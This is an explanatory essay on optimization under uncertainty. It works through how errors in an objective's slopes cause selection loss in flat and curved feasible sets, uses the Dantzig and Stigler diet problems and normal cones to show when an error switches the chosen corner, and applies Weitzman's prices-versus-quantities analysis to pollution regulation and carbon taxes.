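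*Lectures on Parametric Optimization* (Still, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that when a problem's data change, the best attainable score is much steadier than the decision. For one programme with a stated slope s and curvature λ, the best stated score is s²/(2λ) when s is between −λ and λ, and |s| − ½λ beyond that range. The two formulas join smoothly, whereas the chosen level abruptly stops changing when it reaches a limit. A planner who watched only the score would see little sign that a programme had switched from a full increase to a full cut.

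### How much a wrong sign costs

In a completely flat programme, choosing the wrong sign loses 2|gᵢ|, because the level is 2 units from where it should be and each unit is worth |gᵢ|. The error eᵢ can reverse the sign only if it points the opposite way from the true slope gᵢ and is at least as large, so the loss is at most 2|eᵢ|. An error of 0.01 can make the planner cut a programme worth 0.009 per unit, but not one worth 0.5.

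Errors thus reverse the choice only for programmes where a full increase and a full cut have almost the same true value. To see how much this helps on average, suppose that the true slopes and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations γ and ε respectively.

We can find the share of wrong signs geometrically. Plot each programme as a point, with gᵢ/γ on the horizontal axis and eᵢ/ε on the vertical axis. Because both coordinates are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The true slope changes sign across the vertical axis, and the stated slope changes sign across a line tilted away from it by an angle of arctan(ε/γ). The planner gets the sign wrong for points in the two wedges between these lines. Together the wedges take up 2 arctan(ε/γ) of the full 2π, so:

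share of wrong signs = arctan(ε/γ)/π

To find the value lost, note that a stated slope s exaggerates the true slope on average. The expected true slope, given s, is sγ²/(γ² + ε²). The average size of s is √(2/π) × √(γ² + ε²), so following its sign earns an average of √(2/π) × γ²/√(γ² + ε²) per programme. With perfect information the planner would earn √(2/π) × γ. Comparing the two gives:

share of attainable value lost = 1 − γ/√(γ² + ε²)

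| Error spread ÷ slope spread (ε/γ) | Programmes with the wrong sign | Attainable value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 11% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 55% |
| 10 | 47% | 90% |

When the errors are a tenth as large as the true slopes, the planner sends about 32 of the 1,000 programmes to the wrong limit but loses only half a per cent of the value. The loss is small because these programmes have true slopes averaging about 0.06γ, compared with 0.8γ for all programmes. If γ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the attainable value is about 80 and the expected loss is about 0.4. The cap on the loss for errors of that size, 2|eᵢ| summed over the programmes, averages 16.

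Large errors do much more harm, and the stated score does not reflect it. With γ and ε both equal to 0.1, the planner obtains about 56 of the attainable 80, but its total under the stated objective is about 113.

For small errors, the share lost is approximately ε²/(2γ²), so halving the errors cuts the loss by about three-quarters. In *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) proved that this quadratic pattern holds for linear objectives on any bounded flat-sided set if the true slopes vary smoothly from case to case. An error of size ε can change the decision only when the true slopes are within a distance of order ε from a tie, which happens in a fraction of cases of order ε. Each changed decision loses an amount of order ε, so the average loss is of order ε². In their simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube (the planner's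 problem with three programmes), the loss grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02.

A simpler example from Hu and colleagues has a single decision between −1 and 1. In each case, the true cost per unit is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If every estimate is wrong by the same amount θ, the decision is wrong only when the true cost lies between 0 and θ. This happens in a fraction θ/2 of cases, and the average loss in those cases is θ, so the expected loss is ½θ². For θ = 0.1, that is 0.005, compared with a cap of 0.2.

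This affects how quickly the loss falls with more data. If someone estimates θ in this example by least squares from n observations, the size of the error and the cap both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the expected loss is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise. A hundred times as much data would reduce the cap by a factor of 10 and the loss by a factor of 100. In the general version, Hu and colleagues assume that the chance of a gap smaller than δ between the best corner of the set and the next best is at most proportional to δ raised to a power α. With well-behaved estimates, the loss then shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −(1 + α)/2. This rate is 1/√n if α is 0, which places no restriction on near-ties, and 1/n if α is 1.

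Only errors near a tie affect the decision, which is a reason to fit the estimates by minimising selection loss directly instead of making them as accurate as possible. Hu and colleagues found that whether this works better depends on the model. They proved that when the model can represent the true relationship, estimating first and then optimising can reduce the loss much faster as data accumulate. But in simulations of finding the cheapest route across a grid, a method that took the decision into account did better when both methods used a linear model too simple to represent the true relationship.

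Knowing where the near-ties are can also help decide which estimates to improve. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested this on a battery used to buy and sell electricity over 24 hours. They had a fixed number of simulated price scenarios and assigned more of them to situations where price errors were most likely to change the decision. The loss was 30.8% lower than when they spread the scenarios evenly.

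All these averages depend on how the errors relate to the true slopes. Suppose every programme has a true slope of 0.009, and a mistaken assumption shared by all the estimates lowers every stated slope by 0.01. Every programme is then a near-tie whose stated slope has the wrong sign, so the planner cuts all 1,000 programmes and loses 18, close to the cap of 20. Errors that share a source, or that are largest where the truth is least favourable, can produce losses like this. The cap still holds in such cases, but the losses may not follow the quadratic pattern.

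### How the shape of the set affects the cap

The 1,000 small errors can add up to a loss of 20 because the planner can move every programme to its limit at once. Other limits might restrict how much the programmes can move together.

In general, eᵀ(x̂ − x\*) is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of eᵀx in the feasible set. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, call this difference the "linear optimization gap". When the feasible set consists of all decisions with norm at most 1, the gap is twice the dual norm of e, which is the largest value of eᵀx in that set.

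The table compares three measures of size. Every entry of e is 0.01 in size.

| Limit on the levels | Dual norm of e | Cap with 1,000 programmes | Cap with 10,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each level is between −1 and 1 (a box) | Sum of the absolute errors | 20 | 200 |
| The squared levels add up to at most 1 (a Euclidean ball of radius 1) | Square root of the sum of squared errors | 0.63 | 2 |
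| The absolute levels add up to at most 1 | Largest absolute error | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the box, the worst decision for a given e sets each level to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its error, so all the errors count in full. VinUniversity's *Dual norm* (2023), a textbook page, uses the same choice of signs to show that the bound is attainable. In the ball, a planner who moves all 1,000 programmes equally can move each one by at most 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so the errors add up only in proportion to the square root of the number of programmes. Under the third limit, moving one programme by a full unit uses up the whole allowance. Spreading the allowance over several programmes only averages their errors, so no decision can do more harm than spending it all on the programme with the largest error.

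If the errors are random instead of equal in size, the third cap rises with the number of programmes, but slowly. For 1,000 independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest is typically about 0.034 in size, so the cap is about 0.07.

Using the dual norm that matches the set can also give a tighter cap than ‖e‖D. Suppose that only one programme has an error, of size 0.32. The Euclidean size of e is the same as when all 1,000 errors are 0.01, so ‖e‖D is still 20. But the sum of the absolute errors is 0.32, and the dual-norm cap for the box is 0.63. This cap is tighter because an error in one programme can move the decision only along one side of the box, while D is the distance between opposite corners.

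Some caps in the table are smaller partly because those sets offer less value to gain. If every true slope is 0.1 in size, the planner can gain at most 100 in the box, about 3.2 in the ball and 0.1 under the third limit. The cap is 20% of that gain in all three cases, so the shape of the set gives no relative advantage.

The shape matters more when the value is concentrated in a few programmes. Suppose one programme has a true slope of 1, the other 999 have slopes of 0.009, and the stated objective underrates every slope by 0.01. In the box, the planner increases the valuable programme but cuts all the others, and loses about 18 when the largest possible gain was 10. In the ball, the planner loses about 0.05 out of a possible gain of 1.04. Under the third limit, the planner puts everything into the valuable programme and loses nothing.

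The ball's rounded surface also limits how far errors can move the best decision. As we saw earlier, a curved constraint can supply curvature that the objective lacks. El Balghiti and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear objectives on "strongly convex" sets, whose boundaries are rounded everywhere. On a Euclidean ball of radius 1, changing the slopes moves the best decision by at most the size of the change divided by the size of the original or changed list of slopes, whichever is smaller. If every true slope is 0.1 in size and every error 0.01, the best decision moves by at most 0.32/2.85, or about 0.11, although the ball is 2 across. The selection loss is then at most 0.32 × 0.11, or about 0.035, far below the cap of 0.63.

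This protection disappears if the slopes are about as small as the errors, because the stated slopes could then point in almost any direction. Sets with flat sides lack it altogether, because a small error near a tie can move the decision to a different corner.

### What tighter limits cost

All the caps so far compare the planner's choice with the best decision inside the feasible set. If the limits rule out a better decision, the planner also bears an exclusion cost. Let x° be the best decision with no limits. The total loss is:

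f(x°) − f(x̂) = [f(x°) − f(x\*)] + [f(x\*) − f(x̂)]

The first bracket is the exclusion cost and the second is the selection loss. Shrinking the feasible set never lowers the exclusion cost. It often lowers the selection loss, but not always, as the earlier example of the firm and its wage showed. For separable concave programmes with limits of −r and r on every level, reducing r never raises the selection loss, because it never widens the gap between the right level and the chosen one.

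Suppose two programmes each have a curvature of 0.1. The true best level of the first is 2, and the planner estimates it correctly. The true best level of the second is 0, but a slope error of 0.4 makes 4 look best. The same limit, r, applies to both.

| Limit on each level | Exclusion cost | Selection loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 | 0.125 |
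| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Tightening the limit from 4 to 2 removes three-quarters of the loss and excludes only levels that neither programme should have. Below 2, the limit starts to hold back the first programme, but the total loss keeps falling until the limit reaches 1. Below 1, the loss from exclusion grows faster than the selection loss falls. Forbidding any change results in the same total loss as a limit of 2.

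The planner cannot draw up this table without knowing the errors, but the total loss changes slowly near its minimum. Any limit between 0.5 and 1.5 keeps it at or below 0.125.

In the fully flat case with random errors, tighter limits make the planner worse off on average. With γ and ε both at 0.1 and limits of −1 and 1, the selection loss is about 23, and the planner still gains about 56. Halving the limits to −0.5 and 0.5 would halve the selection loss to about 12, but also the gain to about 28. Measured against the wider limits, the exclusion cost is about 40, so the total loss rises from 23 to 52. The planner does better to keep acting on the stated slopes because, although inaccurate, they have the right sign for three programmes in four. Tighter limits would help if the errors were more like the shared mistake described above, which made the planner cut every programme. The planner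 would then lose 9 compared with leaving the programmes unchanged, and halving the limits would reduce this loss to 4.5.

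## Which corner is chosen: diet planning and a triangle

In a linear program, the objective and constraints are all linear, so the objective has no curvature and the feasible set has flat sides that meet at corners. George Dantzig, who devised the simplex method, the standard way of solving these problems, once used a linear program to plan his own meals. *The Diet Problem* (1990) recounts how his doctor told him to lose weight in the early 1950s. He entered data on more than 500 foods into a computer, along with nutritional requirements and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to feel as full as possible, so his stated objective was to maximize the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

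The first menu was plausible except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then limited himself to three cubes a day, and he describes this as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

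The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. After he limited bran too, the fourth menu was almost the same but replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, apparently because the two have similar nutrients. His wife, Anne, then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Each limit worked only for the food it covered. Three bouillon cubes do little harm, however badly the objective overrates them, but limiting bouillon did not restrict bran, nor did limiting bran restrict molasses. A single limit of half a pound on any one food would have excluded all four absurd quantities, though it would still have allowed far too much salt.

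### Why so few foods appear

A linear objective has a best decision at a corner, as long as the feasible set has corners and the score cannot rise forever. Any decision that is not at a corner lies between two other allowed decisions, so the optimiser can move either way along the line through them. The score changes at a constant rate along this line, so at least one of the two directions does not lower it. The optimiser can move that way until it meets another constraint, then repeat this until it has no free direction left. It is then at a corner, with a score at least as high as at the start.

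With n variables, a corner needs n independent binding constraints. This explains why the best diet usually contains only a few foods. In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that met nine requirements for calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. No direct method existed, so he began by discarding every food that gave less of each nutrient per dollar than some other food, as Bassi explained in *The Diet Problem Revisited* (1976). By experimenting with the rest, he found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

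In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators applied the simplex method to Stigler's data. According to Dantzig, they took about 120 man-days and found that the cheapest diet cost $39.69. A modern computer solves the problem in a fraction of a second. Google's programming tutorial *The Stigler Diet Problem* gives a cost of $39.66 for a diet of wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans.

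A corner of this problem needs 77 binding constraints, but there are only nine nutritional minimums. The rest must be the rules that no quantity can be negative, so at least 68 foods are at zero. In Google's solution, only five minimums bind (calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C), which leaves 72 foods at zero and five in the diet. The diet has about twice the required protein and five times the required iron. Bassi found the same pattern with 1975 prices, 117 foods and 16 requirements. The cheapest diet had seven foods and met seven requirements exactly.

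When a food reaches its upper limit, that limit also becomes a binding constraint, which can make room for another food in the diet. In *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, Wallingford and Masters (2025) note that early diet models often had only minimums for a few nutrients, so their solutions contained a few foods in extreme quantities. Their own model has 21 lower and 16 upper bounds on nutrients and produces a set of familiar foods that students can imagine eating.

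### When an error changes the corner

Wallingford and Masters also give an example with only two foods. A serving of black beans costs 36 cents and contains 2.71 mg of iron. A serving of butternut squash costs 51 cents and contains 0.98 mg of iron and 745 mcg of vitamin A. The diet must provide between 18 and 45 mg of iron a day and between 700 and 3,000 mcg of vitamin A. These limits form a parallelogram, and its cheapest corner is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, at $2.75 a day. (This diet provides less than half the energy an adult needs, so they go on to add corn flour.)

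The price of squash could be wrong without changing this answer, as long as it stays above 13 cents a serving. The diet needs 0.94 servings of squash for vitamin A at any price. More would be worthwhile only if squash were a cheaper source of iron than beans, which supply iron at about 13.3 cents per milligram, and squash would match that at 13 cents a serving. Below that price, the best diet jumps to 5.19 servings of beans and 4.03 of squash.

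The set of objectives for which a corner wins is its normal cone. If g is the list of slopes of an objective to be maximised, the normal cone of a corner v is:

N(v) = {g : gᵀ(w − v) ≤ 0 for every other corner w}

In a cost problem, g is the list of prices, each with a minus sign. The set of g for which a given corner is best is a cone, because doubling every price leaves the best corner unchanged. The cones of a bounded set's corners cover every direction and overlap only at their borders, where two or more corners tie. In the earlier example of 1,000 public programmes with limits of −1 and 1, each cone is one combination of signs, so an error mattered only if it reversed a sign.

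An error e in the slopes changes the objective from g to g + e. If both lie in the same cone, the decision stays the same and nothing is lost. If the error carries the objective across a border, the decision jumps to another corner. At the border, the two corners have the same stated score, so (g + e)ᵀ(w − v) = 0. Rearranging gives the true value lost by switching from v to w:

gᵀ(v − w) = eᵀ(w − v)

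When the stated price is just wrong enough to switch the diet, the loss therefore equals the error times the change in servings, which is the cap derived earlier for limited actions. A small error can change the diet a lot, but only a large error can cause a large loss. If squash truly costs 14 cents but the stated price is 12 cents, the diet includes about three servings too many, and the loss is only 3 cents a day. If the true price is 51 cents, the stated price has to be 38 cents too low before the diet changes, and the loss then jumps from zero to $1.17.

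Stigler's diet came close to such a border. As Gass and Harris noted in *Stigler's diet problem* (2001), his solution contained evaporated milk where the optimal one has beef liver. At the shadow prices, which are the multipliers on the nutritional minimums, a dollar's worth of each food in the optimal diet provides nutrients worth exactly one dollar. With Google's data, a dollar's worth of evaporated milk provides nutrients worth 95.6 cents. If its price were recorded as slightly more than 4.4% too low, an error of about a third of a cent on a 6.7-cent can, milk would replace liver in the stated optimum.

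| Food | Cheapest diet, per year | Diet chosen after the price error |
|---|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | 378 lb | 301 lb |
| Wheat flour | 299 lb | 359 lb |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | 111 lb |
| Spinach | 23 lb | 23 lb |
| Beef liver | 2.6 lb | None |
| Evaporated milk | None | 47 cans |
| True cost | $39.66 | $39.80 |

The error changes the quantity of beans by 77 pounds but adds only 14 cents to the yearly cost. Someone who disliked milk might care far more about the change, but the stated objective includes only cost, not taste.

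### Margins between corners

The smallest error that could make a rival corner w tie with the best corner v has size gᵀ(v − w) / ‖v − w‖, which is the true gap between the two corners divided by the distance between them. The margin of the best corner is the smallest of these sizes over all rivals, and any error smaller than the margin doesn't change which corner is chosen.

Forecasters who minimise selection loss directly therefore need only put each forecast in the right cone. For linear regression, *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) states that the best coefficients are those that map the predictors into the normal cone of the feasible set.

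Fitting a model to this target is difficult, however, because the decision loss is constant while the forecast stays inside one cone and can jump when it crosses a border. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) gives these possible jumps and the loss's non-convexity as the reason for using a smoother substitute. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived a convex one. They proved that minimising it also minimises the decision loss when the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean, and their other mild conditions hold.

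One test of the method was to find the cheapest route through a network, where each possible route is a corner. A linear model fitted with the substitute chose better routes than random forests, a much more flexible forecasting method, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. The linear model could not forecast every cost well, but fitting it with the substitute reduced the errors that would change which route was chosen.

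Looking only at which corner is chosen also discards information. Hu and colleagues showed this in the one-decision example described earlier, where the model has to locate the point at which the best choice changes sign. Past cases show which side of that point they fall on, but many possible positions of the point between two neighbouring cases produce the same decisions. A method that fits the decisions directly has no basis for choosing among these positions, whereas ordinary least squares also uses the sizes of the observed costs. With n observations, the loss in their simulations fell roughly as 1/n with least squares, but only as about 1/n^(2/3) with the direct method.

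Without the earlier assumption that near-ties are rare, no learning method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Hu and colleagues' lower bound on the loss is also proportional to how far the least prominent corner sticks out from the set formed by the others. If that distance is small, choosing the wrong corner may add little to the loss.

### A correct constraint that makes the choice worse

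Restricting an optimiser to a smaller set can do harm, even when we know the best decision lies in that set. *Risk reversal for least squares estimators under nested convex constraints* (Al-Ghattas, 2026) gives a simple case.

The task is to estimate an unknown point from a noisy observation by choosing the allowed point nearest to the observation. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the true point is (0, 0). The smaller set of allowed points is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1/c, 1), where c > 0. The larger set is the triangle formed by adding the corner (0, 1). Both sets contain the true point, so both constraints are correct.

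Take c = 0.5, which puts the far corner at (2, 1), and suppose that the noise is very large. Finding the nearest allowed point x to the observation is equivalent to maximising

uᵀx − ‖x‖²/(2σr)

where u is the direction of the noise and σr is its length. As σ grows, the second term vanishes and leaves a linear objective, uᵀx. The estimate then goes to whichever corner has u in its normal cone. Since the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, the probability of choosing a corner is the angle of its cone divided by 360°.

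On the segment, each end has a cone of 180°, so each is chosen half the time. In a triangle, each corner's cone is 180° minus the corner's angle, so sharper corners are chosen more often. The angles at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) are about 63°, 27° and 90°, so their cones are about 117°, 153° and 90°.

| Corner | Squared distance from the truth | Probability on the segment | Probability on the triangle |
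|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 50% | 32.4% |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 50% | 42.6% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Not allowed | 25% |
| Expected squared error | | 2.5 | 2.38 |

Adding (0, 1) takes 17.6 percentage points from the correct corner and 7.4 from the worst one. Each point taken from the worst corner matters more, because choosing that corner loses 5, while choosing (0, 1) loses only 1. The tighter constraint does worse because it removes a moderately bad option that would sometimes have been chosen instead of a very bad one. The firm that lost access to capital in the earlier wage example was in a similar position.

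The result depends on the triangle's shape. Al-Ghattas showed that, with very large noise, the segment is worse for any c below 1 and better for any c above 1. He also found pairs of sets where the tighter constraint raises the worst-case error over all the true points the set allows. In one pair, both triangles have corners at (0, 0) and (4/3, 1). The third corner is at (1.3, 1) in the smaller triangle and (0.5, 1) in the larger. With very large noise, the worst-case expected squared error is about 1.39 on the smaller triangle and 1.32 on the larger.

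When the noise is small, the ordering in the first example reverses. The estimate stays near the truth, so only the directions available from that point matter. From there, the segment looks like a ray. Half the time the noise points away from the ray and the estimate is exactly right. Otherwise, the error is the part of the noise along the ray. The expected squared error is therefore about σ²/2. The triangle looks like a wedge, which retains more of the noise, so its expected squared error is about 0.85σ².

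More generally, any direction in which you can move from the truth while staying within a convex set is also available in a larger convex set that contains it. Al-Ghattas used this to prove that a correct, tighter constraint cannot increase the leading term of the error, which is proportional to σ². If the leading terms are equal, smaller terms determine which set gives the smaller error, and he left open whether the tighter constraint can then give the larger one.

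These results are consistent with the cap on selection loss. We can treat the problem as the quadratic model with a curvature of 1 in every direction, where the true objective is −½ times the squared distance from the truth and the noise is the slope error. The selection loss is then half the squared error, so it averages 1.25 on the segment and about 1.19 on the triangle. Both sets have a diameter of √5, so they have the same cap. The loss cannot exceed 2.5 in either set, since no allowed point is more than √5 from the truth. Tightening a correct constraint can therefore raise the average loss even though it cannot raise the cap.

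### Curved and flat-sided sets

As we saw earlier, when the boundary is rounded, a linear objective's best decision moves gradually as the slopes change instead of jumping. On a circle of radius 1, an error e in the slopes moves the decision by about ‖e⊥‖/‖g‖ and causes a loss of about ‖e⊥‖²/(2‖g‖), where g is the vector of true slopes and e⊥ is the part of e perpendicular to g.

The next table compares this circle with a square whose corners are at (±1, ±1). The true slopes are 1 and 0.05, and the second is too low in the stated objective.

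| Error in the second slope | Move on the square | Loss on the square | Move on the circle | Loss on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| −0.06 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.0018 |
| −0.10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |

On the square, an error causes no loss until it exceeds the margin of 0.05, at which point the decision jumps across the whole set. On the circle, even a small error causes some loss, but the loss grows gradually with the error. Averaged over many cases, the loss on a flat-sided set can also be roughly quadratic in the error, but it comes from occasional large jumps.

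The protection inside a cone also applies to nearest-point estimates. Fang and Guntuboyina (2019), in *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification*, studied cases in which the true point lies outside the allowed set, so the best possible estimate is the nearest allowed point. On a flat-sided set, the same corner can be the nearest allowed point for a whole region of outside points. If the true point lies well inside that region, small noise leaves the estimate exactly at the corner. If the true point is the corner itself, the same noise can move the estimate into the set or along its edges. Noise may therefore change an optimiser's choice less when its target lies outside the allowed set than when the target is at a corner of the set.

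A ball has no such regions, because each point on its surface is nearest only to the outside points directly above it. But tightening a constraint can increase the error even when the set is rounded. Al-Ghattas proved that when noise is very large, shrinking a ball around a fixed centre always reduces the expected error for a true point inside the smaller ball, but shrinking an ellipse may not. If the true point is at the centre of an ellipse with semi-axes a and b, the expected squared error is a² − ab + b². With a = 1, narrowing the ellipse from b = 0.5 to b = 0.1 raises the error from 0.75 to 0.91, because most noise directions send the estimate close to one of the narrow ellipse's two distant tips.

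### When the corner itself moves

In a diet problem, prices determine the objective, and the nutrient content of each food determines the constraints. Errors in the constraints move the corners themselves. These errors can be large. Dantzig recalls Stigler's example of apples, whose vitamin C content ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 grams depending on the variety.

If the binding constraints at a corner are Ax = b, a small error δ in the limits b moves the corner by A⁻¹δ. When two of the constraints are nearly parallel, A⁻¹ has large entries, so a small error can move the corner a long way, just as slightly shifting one of two nearly parallel lines moves their crossing point a long way.

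Suppose a diet made up of foods A and B must provide at least 10 units of one nutrient and at least 10.1 units of a second. A serving of either food provides 1 unit of the first nutrient. A serving of A provides 1 unit of the second nutrient, and a serving of B provides 1.02. The constraints cross at five servings of each food. If someone mistakenly sets the second minimum at 10.14, the crossing point moves to three servings of A and seven of B, so a 0.4% error in one requirement changes each quantity by 40%.

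The corner also has a very narrow normal cone, so it is the best diet only if the second food costs between 0% and 2% more than the first. If the second food is cheaper than the first, the best diet contains only the second, and if it costs over 2% more, only the first. But these changes in diet need not cost much, because the foods are near-substitutes. At prices of 1 and 1.01, the mistaken requirement raises the cost of the diet only from 10.05 to 10.07.

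Nearly parallel constraints can do far more damage when they face each other and form a thin wedge. Suppose that y cannot be negative, that 0.01x + y cannot exceed 0.1, and that each unit of x is worth 1. The best corner is at x = 10. Its normal cone is almost 180° wide, so errors in the objective will rarely change the choice. But if someone mistakenly sets the limit at 0.08, x falls to 8 and the decision-maker loses 2 units of value. If they set it at 0.12, the optimiser chooses x = 12, which breaks the true limit. The multiplier on this constraint is 100, so each error of 0.01 in the limit changes the attainable value by 1. Checking the multipliers would reveal this danger, which a test of whether the same corner wins under slightly different objectives would miss.

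## Regulating by price or by quantity when costs are nearly flat

A regulator who wants a factory to clean its exhaust can pay the owner for each unit of pollution removed and let the owner decide how much to remove, or order the owner to remove a fixed amount. The payment changes the owner's objective, while the order restricts the owner's actions. A regulator who knew all the costs and benefits could reach the best outcome either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which method does better when the regulator is unsure of the costs.

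He thought economists tended to prefer prices and other people direct orders, and that economic theory supported neither preference as a general rule. He was not persuaded by the usual claim that prices need less information, because finding the right price takes the same knowledge as finding the right quantity.

### Deriving the advantage of prices

Let q be the amount produced, such as tonnes of pollution removed. The true objective is B(q) − C(q), the benefit to society minus the producer's cost. The regulator sets a price or a quantity in advance and cannot change it for a while. The producer discovers the true costs by trial and error.

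Let q̂ be the quantity that looks best in advance. Near it, the two slopes are:

- marginal cost = C′ + α + C″(q − q̂)
- marginal benefit = B′ + B″(q − q̂)

C′ is the marginal cost the regulator expects at q̂, and α is the error in that expectation, with mean zero and variance σ². C″, the curvature of costs, is how fast marginal cost rises with output. B″ is negative because each extra unit brings less benefit than the last. At q̂, expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, so B′ = C′.

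If the regulator orders q̂, output is q̂ whatever the costs turn out to be. If the regulator sets a price instead, the producer increases output until marginal cost equals that price. The best price is C′, which gives an output of q̂ − α/C″. Output misses the target by the error α divided by the curvature C″, as in the quadratic model at the start.

Call this miss d. Compared with producing q̂, it changes benefits by B′d + ½B″d² and costs by (C′ + α)d + ½C″d². Since B′ and C′ cancel, the net gain is −αd + ½(B″ − C″)d². The average of −αd is σ²/C″ and the average of d² is σ²/C″², so the expected advantage of prices over quantities is:

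Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

The first term is negative and measures the benefit lost because output varies. The second measures the cost saved because the producer makes more when production is cheap and less when it is expensive. Regulating by price is better when C″ is larger than −B″, that is, when costs have more curvature than benefits. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally, unless it is related to the uncertainty about costs.

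### What happens as costs become flatter

With B″ = −1 and σ = 1, the table shows each method's expected loss relative to q̂ − α/(C″ − B″), the output that someone who knew α would choose.

| Curvature of costs, C″ | Standard deviation of output under a price | Loss under a price | Loss under a fixed quantity | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | +0.045 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.167 | +0.125 |
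| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45.5 | 0.45 | −45 |

When marginal costs are nearly flat, Weitzman wrote, "the smallest miscalculation or change" results in much more or much less output than the regulator wanted. The true objective in the last row has a curvature of 1.1, nearly all of it from the benefits. But a price replaces the curved benefit function with a straight line, so the producer's objective has a curvature of only 0.1, which comes from costs.

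A fixed quantity leaves only one feasible choice, so all of its loss is exclusion cost. In this example, that loss averages at most 0.5, however flat costs become. The loss under a price is all selection loss and has no such limit.

Weitzman concluded that prices can fail disastrously far more often than quantities can. With the benefits used above, the advantage of prices peaks at 0.125, when C″ is 2, while their disadvantage can grow without limit. Their advantage can grow without limit only if both curvatures approach zero and benefits remain flatter than costs.

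Regulators may not know the curvature of costs either. Weitzman worked out a version in which the producer's response to a price, 1/C″, is uncertain. If its standard deviation is δ times its mean, the first term of Δ is multiplied by 1 + δ². If the mean response is 1/2, as in the row where C″ is 2, prices lose their whole advantage once δ reaches 1.

Costs can also be flat in stretches, as in the linear programs of the previous section. A factory with a few production methods, each with a constant cost per unit, has a cost curve made of straight segments that meet at kinks. On a straight segment Δ is minus infinity, and at a kink it is zero.

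Some of Weitzman's examples have sharply curved benefits instead. A rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines could do it more cheaply than others, but a price might bring too few planes. In manufacturing, a shortage of a specialised ball bearing leaves other parts, machines and workers idle along the production line, while a surplus only goes into storage.

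### What a fixed quantity gives up

A fixed quantity makes no use of what the producer learns about costs. Suppose anyone can buy or sell the product abroad at a fixed price, so that the benefit function is a straight line and B″ is zero. With C″ at 0.1, output under a price still has a standard deviation of 10, but Δ is now +5. All that variation is useful, since the producer is responding correctly to costs that the regulator can't see. (The same trade-off arises when a principal decides how much discretion to leave an informed agent.)

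The case for prices is also stronger when there are many producers. A single price leads them all to produce at the same marginal cost, so low-cost producers make more and high-cost ones make less. Individual quotas cannot shift production in this way. If the cost errors are independent, the resulting errors in each producer's output also partly cancel in the total.

Take n similar producers whose combined costs have curvature C″, and let ρ be the correlation between any two cost errors. Weitzman's formula then becomes:

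Δ = (σ²B″/(2C″²)) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) + σ²/(2C″)

With C″ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the advantage of prices over quantities is −45 for one producer, 0 for ten producers with independent errors, and +4.5 for a hundred. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage is about −20 for a hundred producers, and adding more hardly helps. A new technology or a jump in fuel prices could affect all the producers at once, and little of their error would then cancel out.

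Tradable permits avoid some of this dilemma. The regulator fixes the total and producers trade shares of it at a market price, so the producers with the lowest costs still supply most of it. Weitzman pointed out, though, that the regulator must still decide whether to control the total by quantity or by price.

### Carbon taxes and emission caps

Greenhouse gases are the best-known application. The harm they do depends on the stock in the atmosphere, which one year's emissions barely change, so the marginal benefit of cutting this year's emissions is nearly the same however much is cut. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) extends the formula to include the decay of the stock, discounting, growth in benefits, and cost errors that persist from year to year.

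They put the uncertainty in marginal cost at $13 per ton of carbon and its slope at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ dollars per ton squared. A tax would therefore typically miss its target by about 80 million tons, out of yearly emissions of 5 billion. In the first year, the tax was worth about $520 million more than the best quantity policy, which was worth $225 million. Marginal benefits would have to be 7,300 times steeper for the two methods to do equally well. If the policy stayed in place for 40 years, the tax's advantage came to $35 billion, and marginal benefits would have to be 360 times steeper.

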